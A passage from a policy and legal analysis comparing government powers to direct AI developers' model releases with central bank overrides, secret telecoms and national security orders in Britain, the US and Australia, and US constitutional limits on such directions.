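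### When secrecy protects the banker

Geraats shows that a central bank can also gain some freedom by keeping information from the government. In her model, the bank sees disturbances in the money market that the government sees only partly, so the government can't tell whether tight money reflects a strict banker or a sensible response to events. If it overrides the bank, it has to set the money supply itself without knowing what the economy needs, so it hesitates even when overriding would do it no political harm. In one numerical example, the range of policies the government tolerates grows from 2 units when it has full information to more than 5 when it has none.

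Geraats's historical example is the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker. In October 1979 it began targeting the money supply, which made it harder for Congress to judge whether high interest rates came from the Fed's policy or from market forces. She argues that this shielded the Fed from political pressure during a painful campaign against inflation.

She also found in survey data from 92 countries that less independent central banks explained their policies less, with a correlation of 0.43 between independence and transparency. This fits her theory that banks under pressure hide information, but independent banks might explain more simply because they owe the public more explanation. To separate the two, she compared countries with and without fixed exchange rates, since a bank that has to defend a fixed rate has little discretion to protect. The correlation was weaker in the fixed-rate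 group (0.26 compared with 0.45), but this supports her theory only slightly, because the group had just 31 countries and a difference of this size could easily be chance. Briault and colleagues found that more independent banks tended to be less accountable in 14 industrialised countries, though their measure covered more than how well a bank explains its policies.

Whether openness protects the banker therefore depends on who has to be open. It can help if the government must publish its overrides, but it can expose the bank to more interference if the banker must publish economic data.

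Keeping information from the government would probably protect an AI developer less than it protects a central bank. A government that takes over monetary policy has to choose a number, such as an interest rate, and can do damage by choosing the wrong one. Officials need much less knowledge to order a company to withhold a model. If they can't tell how dangerous the model is, they may treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop its release.

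### Where a developer departs from the model

In Lohmann's model, the government wants overrides to be costly because it doesn't trust itself to resist inflation. It appoints a conservative central banker to restrain it, and a cost it could avoid would defeat that purpose. No government appoints an AI developer to restrain it, so the model gives no reason to make overruling a developer costly. Anyone who wants such a cost needs another argument, such as the danger that officials will abuse the power.

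The banker and the government also care about the same two things, inflation and output, and disagree only about their relative importance. A developer wants revenue as well. When it resists officials, it may have better technical judgment than they do, or it may stand to profit from a risk that other people will bear. A higher c protects the developer equally in both cases.

Lohmann's banker loses only control of the policy when overridden. A developer can also lose sales, investors and its customers' trust. If it isn't sure how much officials will tolerate, it has good reason to concede more than it needs to. Publicity can make this worse, because customers who read that the government has stopped a model may conclude that it is unsafe. The developer could therefore fear an announcement more than the officials do.

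To give way just enough, a developer also needs many options that differ only slightly. Sometimes it has them, such as when it can offer a model to more or fewer trusted partners. But once it has published a model's weights, it can't limit who has them. If its only options are 3 and 0 away from the government's position, and c is 4, it has to give in completely.

Finally, a country has one central bank but may have several frontier developers. If a rival already sells an equivalent model, stopping one company does little for security. The government then gains less than d² from the order, while the company still loses customers to its rival.

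## Directions to telecoms companies and other private firms

Governments give binding directions to private companies, usually on grounds of national security. The laws that allow this differ widely in how much they let outsiders find out. A government can separately disclose four things about a direction (the levels of publication): that it exists, its terms, its reasons, and the technical evidence behind it. British ministers gave directions under one telecoms law for years without disclosing any of the four, and later published nearly all of them when using another law.

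### Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act

Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act in 1984 to privatise British Telecom. Section 94 let a minister direct a network operator to do or not do a particular thing in the interests of national security or relations with a foreign government. The minister had to consult the operator first. Parliament set no time limit on directions and appointed nobody to check them.

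Ministers had to publish each direction by laying it before Parliament, unless they believed that disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. They alone judged whether this exception applied, and they did not have to tell Parliament that they had relied on it. They could also impose a non-disclosure order, which legally barred the recipient from revealing the direction.

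From 1998 ministers used section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 to collect communications data in bulk for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and from 2005 for MI5, the domestic security service. Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and by what means, but not what they said. Most of the people in these records were under no suspicion. MPs who voted for the Act could hardly have foreseen this use, because few people outside universities then had access to the internet.

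Privacy International, a campaign group, sued the intelligence agencies in June 2015 over their large databases of personal information, and added section 94 to its claim in September. On 4 November the Home Secretary, Theresa May, admitted the bulk collection, which had gone on for 17 years, while introducing a draft bill on surveillance powers.

The Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO), then the surveillance watchdog, published the first detailed public review of these powers in July 2016. It was the first time an independent statutory body had criticised them, according to Privacy International's *New Report By The Interception Of Communications Commissioner Office Questions Lawfulness*. IOCCO disclosed that 15 directions for bulk data were in force and that each covered traffic data, such as who sent and received a communication. *How bulk acquisition works*, part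 of an official review of bulk powers, recounts IOCCO's warning that the legal duty of secrecy "severely limits what we can say publicly".

MI5 and GCHQ then began sending IOCCO copies of the directions, and new directions specified the data that an operator had to supply, according to IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016. IOCCO still had to ask for copies in 2016, which suggests that anyone outside the agencies had done little checking before then.

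The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies, ruled in October 2016 that the bulk collection had breached the right to privacy until November 2015. It found that the public could not have foreseen the collection from the Act and that oversight had been inadequate. It accepted the collection from the date of May's admission, so the admission improved the agencies' legal position. In 2018 the tribunal also found that Foreign Secretaries had for years unlawfully let GCHQ decide which data to demand.

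Parliament repealed section 94 through the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The agencies now need a warrant approved by a judge to acquire bulk data. The UK government has published a code of practice with rules on record-keeping, errors and complaints, but the warrants remain secret.

The 2016 Act created national security notices and technical capability notices for other orders to operators. A judge must approve these too, but the company may not reveal a notice without the minister's permission. Section 94 did not require a judge's approval, and a company had to keep an order secret only if the minister told it to.

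### The Huawei directions

Parliament required more openness for directions about telecoms equipment. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a minister can designate a supplier as a security concern and direct operators to limit or stop their use of its products. The direction must be necessary for national security and proportionate, and an operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover. The minister must lay the direction before Parliament unless that would be contrary to national security, but can leave out details that would be commercially harmful to publish.

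In October 2022 the government designated the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and issued directions to 35 operators. They had to stop installing Huawei equipment in their 5G networks at once, remove it from the core of their networks by the end of 2023, and remove it from 5G entirely by the end of 2027.

The government also published its reasons. US sanctions had forced Huawei to find new sources of chips, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre no longer thought it could manage the risk of using the redesigned products. Some of the technical evidence was already public, because an official oversight board had issued yearly reports on the flaws engineers found when testing Huawei's equipment.

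When ministers announced the restrictions on Huawei in July 2020, they estimated that these would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The delay and expense come from replacing the equipment, so operators would have faced them under a secret order too. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain while 35 companies removed Huawei's equipment from their networks.

The government consulted the operators and Huawei on a draft of the directions, then moved the deadline for the network core back by 11 months to avoid disrupting services. Ministers could have consulted them in private, so this example supports consulting companies before issuing directions more than it supports publishing the directions.

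### Orders about takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block a takeover, attach conditions to it or reverse it after completion. It also covers transfers of assets such as intellectual property. Ministers use these powers by making a final order, which is a direction to the companies involved. A company that disobeys can be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison.

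The minister must publish a notice of each final order, summarising its effect and the reasons for it, but can leave out material that would harm national security or commercial interests. In July 2022, for example, the minister published notice of an order that stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company because the technology might have military uses.

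In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales. It published a notice explaining that Nexperia might use the site to build expertise in advanced semiconductors at the expense of British capabilities, and might gain access to the know-how of neighbouring firms. The government disclosed that there was a deadline for the sale but withheld the date, which buyers could have used to hold out for a lower price. The public could still judge the decision from the reasons given.

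In the year to March 2023, companies notified the government of 866 deals. The government called in 65 for a full review and made 15 final orders. It does not normally publish the call-ins or the interim orders that can freeze a deal during a review. If companies abandon a deal because they expect a prohibition, the government has no final order to announce.

### Apple's case over a secret notice

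Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts a user's cloud storage so that Apple cannot read most of it. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice in January, requiring it to be able to give British agencies access to encrypted data. Apple withdrew the setting from British customers later in February (Law Society of Ireland, *Britain tried to keep Apple case secret*, 2025).

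Apple then challenged the minister's powers at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government asked the tribunal to keep secret the claim's existence, its details and the names of the parties. It argued that revealing them would damage national security, citing its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a particular notice exists. Computer Weekly reported that officials refused for weeks to confirm the court action.

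On 5 March the government went further and asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal not to announce that any hearing would take place. The judges refused, calling a wholly secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step" (*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025). They listed the hearing with a case number and their own names but not the parties'. The BBC and nine other media organisations, several civil liberties groups and five members of the US Congress then wrote to argue for openness.

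The tribunal heard the government's application in private on 14 March and rejected it on 7 April. The legal test favoured the government, because the tribunal had to accept the minister's view of the danger unless it was irrational or legally flawed. Apple accepted the facts in the Home Office's evidence and disputed only the conclusion that disclosure would do harm. The tribunal nevertheless found that revealing the bare details would not damage national security or the public interest.

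Newspapers around the world had already reported the notice and the court case when the judges ruled. The judges gave their full reasons in a private judgment, so outsiders can't tell how much the leaks mattered. A government might argue that the ruling does not apply where nothing has leaked.

The ruling confirmed that Apple had brought a case about the minister's power to make such notices, but neither side confirmed that Apple had received one, and the judges warned against inferring that the press reports were accurate. The law firm Leigh Day (2025), writing about a parallel complaint by Liberty and Privacy International, could say only that the notice was "apparently" made under section 253 of the 2016 Act.

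Secrecy had also left an ally uninformed. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February that she had not known about the matter until the press reported it. The members of Congress sought permission to discuss the alleged notice with their colleagues, but the tribunal had no power to grant it. The public learned about apparent changes to the British demand from a foreign official and a newspaper. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, and in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users.

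### National security letters in the United States

A national security letter is an FBI demand for a company's customer records that does not need a judge's approval. The FBI can use one to get subscriber details and call records from phone and internet companies, but not the content of messages. The Patriot Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to issue by requiring the FBI to certify only that the records were relevant to a national security investigation. At that time, every letter came with a permanent non-disclosure order.

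Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter from the FBI in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. The FBI withdrew its demand in 2006, but Merrill could not identify himself as the recipient until 2010 or reveal everything in the letter until 2015. Until then, the public could not see how broadly the FBI read the law, which it thought allowed it to use such a letter to obtain a customer's web browsing history and records of online purchases.

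The restrictions also kept information from legislators. Four Connecticut librarians who received a letter in 2005 could not tell Congress about it while members debated whether to renew the Patriot Act. The government let them speak a few weeks after Congress voted to renew the Act.

Congress ordered the Justice Department's Inspector General to audit the FBI's use of national security letters. The Inspector General reported in March 2007 that the FBI had made about 8,500 requests through these letters in 2000 and more than 56,000 in 2004, and that it had given Congress figures that were too low. FBI staff had also sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which no statute authorised. Many of these said that a subpoena would follow, although nobody had asked for one.

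Merrill's case and others gradually limited the secrecy. In 2008 a federal appeals court required the government to justify a non-disclosure order to a judge if the recipient objected, and Congress wrote a similar rule into the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The FBI must now reconsider each order when the investigation closes and, in longer investigations, after three years. In 2017 another appeals court upheld the revised system against a free-speech challenge by the companies Cloudflare and CREDO Mobile.

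Companies have since published some old letters, starting with three that Yahoo released in 2016. They are also allowed to publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad ranges that start at zero, so a company that received one letter can report the same range as a company that received none.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The US government can also stop a private inventor from disclosing an invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must impose a secrecy order and withhold the patent. An inventor who then deliberately reveals the invention can go to prison for up to two years.

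An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it for a year at a time whenever an agency gives notice that the national interest still requires it (Federal Register, 2025). The office tells the applicant about the renewal. Some orders have lasted for decades. The government kept a 1936 application for a hand-operated cipher device secret until 2000.

Anyone can see how many orders exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures:

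| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

A speaker in the patent video *Your patent sucks* says that in fiscal 2025 there were 6,543 orders in effect and 18 orders on private inventors, meaning people who do not work for the government or its contractors.

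New orders rose almost eightfold in four years, and the Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of those issued in 2024. They may have paid for more secret research, or they may have decided that more kinds of invention need to be kept secret. The public can't tell which, because the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out. Over the five years, the office imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81. Because it rescinded so few, the annual renewal looks like a weak check, although some inventions may well need to stay secret for a long time.

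Publicity has occasionally led the government to lift a secrecy order. In 1978 the US patent office imposed orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Both complained to the press, and the government lifted the orders within months. An inventor who obeys such an order in silence has to rely on the agency that requested it to reconsider.

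### Australia's plan to widen its infrastructure directions

If there is a security risk, section 32 of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the Home Affairs minister direct the operator of an asset such as a power grid, port or data centre to do or not do something. The minister must first have an adverse assessment of the company from ASIO, the domestic security agency, have tried to negotiate in good faith, and be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk.

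In March 2026 the government proposed to loosen the first two conditions. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), the minister would only have to obtain and consider ASIO's advice, and to consider whether another regulator could handle the risk more effectively. The department argued that the current conditions cause delay and give uncooperative companies grounds for long court cases. In its example, a data storage provider relies on an overseas contractor with links to a foreign state. After negotiations fail, the minister orders the provider to move the most sensitive access functions back to Australia.

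The paper also proposed a power to restrict high-risk suppliers across a whole sector. The minister can now block a supplier's products only one organisation at a time, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes disclosure delay for most serious cyberattacks*. The maximum penalty for a company that disobeys a direction would rise from A$412,500 to A$3.3 million, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted.

The department said that directions "would not be published", because publication could worsen the security risks or commercial effects. A company could mention a direction if another law required it to. The Act already requires an annual report to Parliament that covers any section 32 directions, so Parliament would still learn that the minister had used the power.

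These proposals came in a consultation paper, not in draft legislation. The government released an exposure draft alongside the paper, but it contained separate rules on risk management, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026).

Most of the 50 submissions to the department gave qualified support or asked for safeguards. The Australian Institute of Company Directors accepted directions as a last resort but found no clear case for "unfettered Ministerial powers" (AICD (2026)). Other submitters wanted to keep the two existing conditions because these help a company understand the basis for a direction.

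The government largely kept its plan for section 32, but the design it chose for a bill is more open elsewhere. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), the minister must publish a notice and invite comments before restricting a supplier for a whole class of companies. If a direction names particular companies, the minister must consult them, but has to consult the supplier only where reasonably practicable. A supplier could therefore lose customers without knowing that the government was responsible.

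Another part of the package would let the minister order a listed company to delay announcing a cyberattack. The delay could initially last up to 30 days and be extended to a maximum of 120, but would end automatically if the news became generally available. The government proposed no similar deadline for publishing a direction.

One submission, from the Australian charity Good Ancestors, dealt specifically with AI. The charity supported the wider powers because many operators could build the same AI model into energy, water and transport systems. If somebody compromised that model, the harm could spread within hours. But Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) argues that the minister cannot identify such a risk without knowing what the model can do and how it has failed. The charity therefore wanted developers to publish safety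 frameworks and test results, and the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, as it has for aircraft.

This is a sound argument for gathering information before using a power. But such a direction would mainly require infrastructure operators to stop using a model. The developer could still sell it to everyone else, so the power is a poor substitute for a direction about release. The submission also called for openness only from developers, and did not address the plan to keep ministers' directions unpublished.

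### What becomes public under each law

| Type of direction | Existence | Terms | Reasons | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 94, before November 2015 | Secret in the bulk data cases | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| UK Huawei directions | Published | Published | Published | Partly published |
| UK final orders on takeovers | Published | Summary | Summary | Not normally published |
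| UK technical capability notices | Secret unless the minister permits disclosure | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| US national security letters | Totals, and some letters years later | In some released letters | Rarely public | Secret |
| US invention secrecy orders | Yearly totals | Secret while in force | Secret, as are the current criteria | Secret |
| Australian section 32 directions, as proposed | Annual report to Parliament | Not published | Not published | Not published |

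The Commerce Department's "is informed" letters, such as the one it sent to Anthropic, are among the more secretive instruments, although recipients may publish them.

Officials greatly expanded their use of section 94 in Britain and national security letters in the United States before most legislators understood what was happening. The laws behind both powers provided for some reporting. British ministers avoided it by relying on an exception that they applied at their own discretion, and the FBI weakened it by giving Congress inaccurate figures. The facts emerged after someone outside the responsible agency gained the right to investigate or went to court.

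In both cases, courts or auditors later found unlawful conduct that had gone on for years, which is a stronger objection to secrecy than growth in the use of these powers. The FBI had good reason to demand more records after the attacks of September 2001, and a fully public law might not have stopped it from doing so. Known cases also give a skewed picture, because a secret power that officials rarely use is unlikely to cause a scandal, and one that is still concealed cannot be counted.

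Publishing totals only partly solves this problem. The totals show that invention secrecy orders have multiplied, but nobody outside the government can judge whether the orders were justified. The notices on takeovers show both how often ministers intervene and why.

None of these disclosures is known to have seriously damaged security. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because governments mostly publish what they consider safe and might not reveal any damage. Cases in which officials had predicted harm are better evidence. The government opposed the release of Merrill's full letter, but in 2015 a judge found no good reason to keep it secret. In Apple's case, judges rejected the Home Office's prediction after reading its evidence, even though they owed it considerable deference. British agencies also kept their bulk data programme after admitting to it, with a clearer legal basis than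 before.

The leak about Apple did cause Britain diplomatic trouble. President Trump compared Britain's reported demand to something one hears about China, and members of his administration complained to the British government. But they objected to the demand itself, and Britain could have avoided much of the surprise by telling the United States in advance.

None of these disclosures revealed an unfixed software flaw that attackers could immediately exploit. Some directions about AI models will rest on that kind of evidence, as the order against Anthropic partly did. The experience of other industries is good reason to think that governments can usually disclose that a direction exists and summarise the reasons for it, but it is little help in judging when they can safely release the technical evidence.

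## How a private developer differs from a public institution

The best-designed powers of direction apply to central banks, which are public bodies with statutory duties. A frontier AI developer is a private company that chose its own business, depends on investors and can take the government to court. These differences affect whether ministers should be able to direct a developer and whether they should have to publish their directions.

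### Where the authority comes from

A central bank sets interest rates because a legislature gave it that job. A minister who overrides the bank takes back a decision that the state had delegated. A private developer may release a model without any delegated authority, because it owns the model and no law forbids the release. A minister who directs a developer therefore needs a different justification, most obviously that the release would harm people who had no say in it. Governments already order companies to recall contaminated food and ground unsafe aircraft on this basis.

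The developer also lacks a public mandate. Elected politicians usually choose the head of a central bank, and legislators can question that person in public. Nobody outside an AI company chose its executives to decide how much cyberattack risk everyone else should bear. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

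There is a case for giving the government some power over a private developer's releases, but a narrower one than the power to override a central bank. Canada's finance minister may issue a directive to the Bank of Canada over a disagreement about policy. A direction to a developer should require evidence of harm to others, because it restricts what a company does with its own property. Publishing the direction would show voters who is responsible and also let customers and investors check whether officials had the legal authority they relied on.

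### The state's other levers

Salib and Skinner list four legal protections that a central bank can have: a law declaring it independent, safeguards against instructions from the executive, secure terms for its leaders, and enough money of its own. A developer has something like the last two by default, because the government neither appoints its chief executive nor pays most of its bills. But officials can pressure a company in ways that would have little effect on a central bank.

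| Lever | Over a central bank | Over a US AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government usually chooses the head | The company's board chooses |
| Dismissal | Usually only on legal grounds | None |
| Budget | Weak if the bank earns its own income | None, apart from government contracts |
| Ownership | The state usually owns the bank | Usually none |
| Purchasing | Little or none | Agencies can stop buying and tell contractors to stop |
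| Permissions | The legislature can change the bank's powers | Officials decide on export licences and mergers |

A government that dislikes a central bank's policy can often wait and appoint new leaders, but it cannot replace a private developer's chief executive. A dangerous release might also cause harm within days. Both differences strengthen the case for a formal power to direct developers.

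The levers in the last two rows make publication more important. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Officials are entitled to choose their suppliers, but if they can also use contracts to influence a release, they can get the result they want without issuing an order that could be published.

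### Profit as a motive

A developer has a financial interest in releasing a model, whereas a central banker's salary does not rise when interest rates fall. The developer usually earns nothing from a model until its release, and many of its costs continue in the meantime. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity was available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year. Revenue may have grown since, but a company with such commitments has a strong reason to release its next model soon.

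Governments that want low inflation appoint central bankers who are more cautious than they are, whereas commercial pressure tends to make a developer less cautious than the public would like about harms that fall on outsiders. This difference is probably the best reason in the comparison for letting the government intervene, though it is not conclusive. Companies also lose money when their products cause disasters, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview at its own expense.

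The profit motive also makes a private developer's objections to a government direction harder to interpret than a public institution's. Outsiders can judge those objections only if they have both sides' reasons. When Australia's Treasurer overrules the central bank, the Treasurer must publish both the government's reasons and the bank's.

### Competitors, other governments and relocation

Unlike a central bank, a private developer has competitors, so officials could use a direction to one developer to favour its rivals. In an essay published days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a government power to block dangerous models but wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein reports. Publishing directions would be one such measure, because rivals and journalists could compare how officials treated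 similar models.

Competition from abroad weakens the case for giving a government power to direct model releases. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less-regulated regions grow faster. A US direction cannot stop a Chinese developer from releasing an equivalent model, but it can still be worth issuing if the American model is months ahead, since defenders could use that time to fix software.

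Frontier developers would find it hard to move to a country that leaves them alone, so the possibility of moving is a weak objection for now. They depend on enormous data centres, specialised staff and long contracts, such as Anthropic's agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Moving a model's weights abroad would also be an export, which the Commerce Department could try to block. A new company choosing where to start could more easily avoid a country with an unpredictable government.

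A developer with customers in many countries may also receive conflicting orders. One government might tell it to withhold a model while another demands access for its banks. Ministers in different countries could coordinate more easily if they knew about each other's directions, although they could share them in confidence without publishing them.

### Whether politicians' short-term incentives matter here

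The usual argument for central bank independence is that politicians get the benefits of low interest rates before the inflation arrives. The timing is less predictable for AI, but an early release can quickly bring investment and prestige, while the harm may come later or never. A politician who thinks mainly about the next election might therefore allow too many releases. But a developer under commercial pressure has the same bias, so the argument does not justify protecting its decisions from the government. If anything, it supports involving an expert body independent of both.

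Politicians may also be too cautious. If a model they allowed causes a disaster, voters will blame them, but few voters will notice the software flaws that went unfixed because a direction kept a model from defenders. Critics have made a similar complaint about drug regulators for decades. This bias is a reason to limit how long a direction can last, since officials gain little personally from lifting one.

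One form of the time-consistency problem does apply. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who set out the problem in 1977, used patents as an example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention, but once the invention exists, the government is tempted to let everyone copy it. Similarly, a government that wants companies to build frontier models has reason to promise not to interfere arbitrarily. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on training, officials can demand concessions because the company cannot recover the money. Investors who expect this will invest less.

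A government can keep its power to issue directions and still make its promise more believable by accepting legal limits on that power and publishing each use. The economics of independence therefore supports a developer's objection to unpredictable directions, but not to directions as such.

### Freedom of speech

An American developer can assert constitutional rights against the government, while a central bank, as part of the state, generally cannot. The developer's strongest First Amendment claim is retaliation, because a court can uphold it without treating an AI model as speech. Officials may not punish a company for its public statements, even by using powers they lawfully hold.

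The digital rights group EFF argues that the Pentagon's sanctions punished Anthropic for publicly refusing to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It says the June export controls, which spared comparable models, may have had the same purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, but the Commerce Department issued them after receiving a specific warning about Anthropic's models, so the evidence of retaliation is weaker than in the Pentagon dispute. Courts have split even on that dispute. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations was unconstitutional retaliation, and in September an appeals court upheld the other, which rested on a different law.

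It is less clear whether releasing a model counts as speech. The best-known precedent began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the government required an export licence. A district court held that his source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the form a computer runs, as Judge Cheryl Krause notes in a more recent case, although *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the panel excluded it.

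*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* concerned files for making plastic guns on a 3D printer. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state without a manufacturer's licence. Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit appeals court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A company must show that the restricted use of its code communicates ideas. Otherwise, she reasoned, people could claim a constitutional right to distribute ransomware. Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain enough in its complaint about what its files expressed.

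The Sixth Circuit took a broader view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It treated source code as protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and considered what the code does only when deciding how strictly to review the restriction. The gun company has asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement (Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026)). New Jersey initially declined to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026)).

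Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights. A training process produces the weights, and no one can read billions of them as an argument. Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer would struggle to show that selling access to a model communicates ideas through its weights. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better case. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) noted that the court's ruling could help technology companies whose code is expressive.

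The case for protecting the model's answers is stronger. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people create with a model as their own speech, but not to give the model speech rights. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Users might therefore have a better claim than the developer when the government withdraws a model. A court could reply that users can say and read the same things with another model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

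### When a direction would be a prior restraint

If releasing a model is speech, an order to withhold it may be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

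The government met this standard once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The case offers some support for blocking the release of weights that would clearly help people build weapons of mass destruction. It offers less support for an order like the one in June, because a judge restrained the magazine after hearing both sides, and the danger was far greater than that of a few software exploits.

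Courts treat licensing more leniently than a ban. Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that a licensing system for speech may need: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June order required a licence, but the Commerce Department published no standard for granting one and did not commit to a deadline. The order would probably have failed if a court had required these safeguards.

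The outcome would also depend on how a court classified the restriction. The government must show that a rule aimed at what a model might tell people is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, but a rule aimed at what software does, regardless of any message, has to meet an easier test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding review and still let the government forbid legal training for designated terrorist groups. National security can therefore justify restrictions on speech, but no court has decided how far this reasoning applies to AI models.

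### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. An order to withhold a model would rarely meet the courts' definition of a taking. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more essential work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

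A developer could still argue that an order restricted its property so severely that the government owed it compensation. Courts would weigh the economic loss, the developer's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The claim would be weak for an 18-day suspension and stronger for a permanent ban on a model that cost billions. However, the Supreme Court has warned that owners of commercial goods should expect that regulation may destroy the goods' value.

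A developer ordered to give its model weights to an agency or publish them would have a serious claim for compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to surrender. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) it accepted that trade secrets can be property, and publishing the weights would destroy their value as a secret.

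Customers such as Legion LegalTech would have more trouble getting compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied it to a company that lost a steel contract when the government requisitioned the supplier's output.

A legislature can offer more compensation than the Constitution requires. The Invention Secrecy Act lets inventors apply for compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order. A similar rule for AI would discourage officials from prolonging directions needlessly. Compensation would be harder to defend if the developer's weak safeguards had made the direction necessary.

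### Due process

The government must also follow a fair procedure before it deprives a company of property. The closest precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Barack Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence behind the decision and a chance to rebut it. The government could keep the classified evidence secret.

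Anthropic could have made a similar argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said the June letter did not give specific details of the national security concern. The argument would have been stronger because Fable was already on sale, and a company has a firmer property interest in an existing business than in a release it hopes to make. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model.

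The government would argue that the matter is urgent. Courts have long let officials seize dangerous food before holding a hearing. The same reasoning could justify an immediate suspension, but the company should then get a hearing quickly. No court has decided how soon that hearing must take place when the product is an AI model.

Export law makes a challenge harder because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the main statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or, as Legion did, that they exceeded their powers.

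### What companies must tell investors

A private company can have legal reasons to reveal an order that the government would have kept quiet. On 24 August 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia gave investors a quarterly forecast that included about $400 million in possible sales to China. Two days later, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing, and the news was public by 31 August (Converge Digest, *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA’s A100 and H100 to China, Russia*, 2022).

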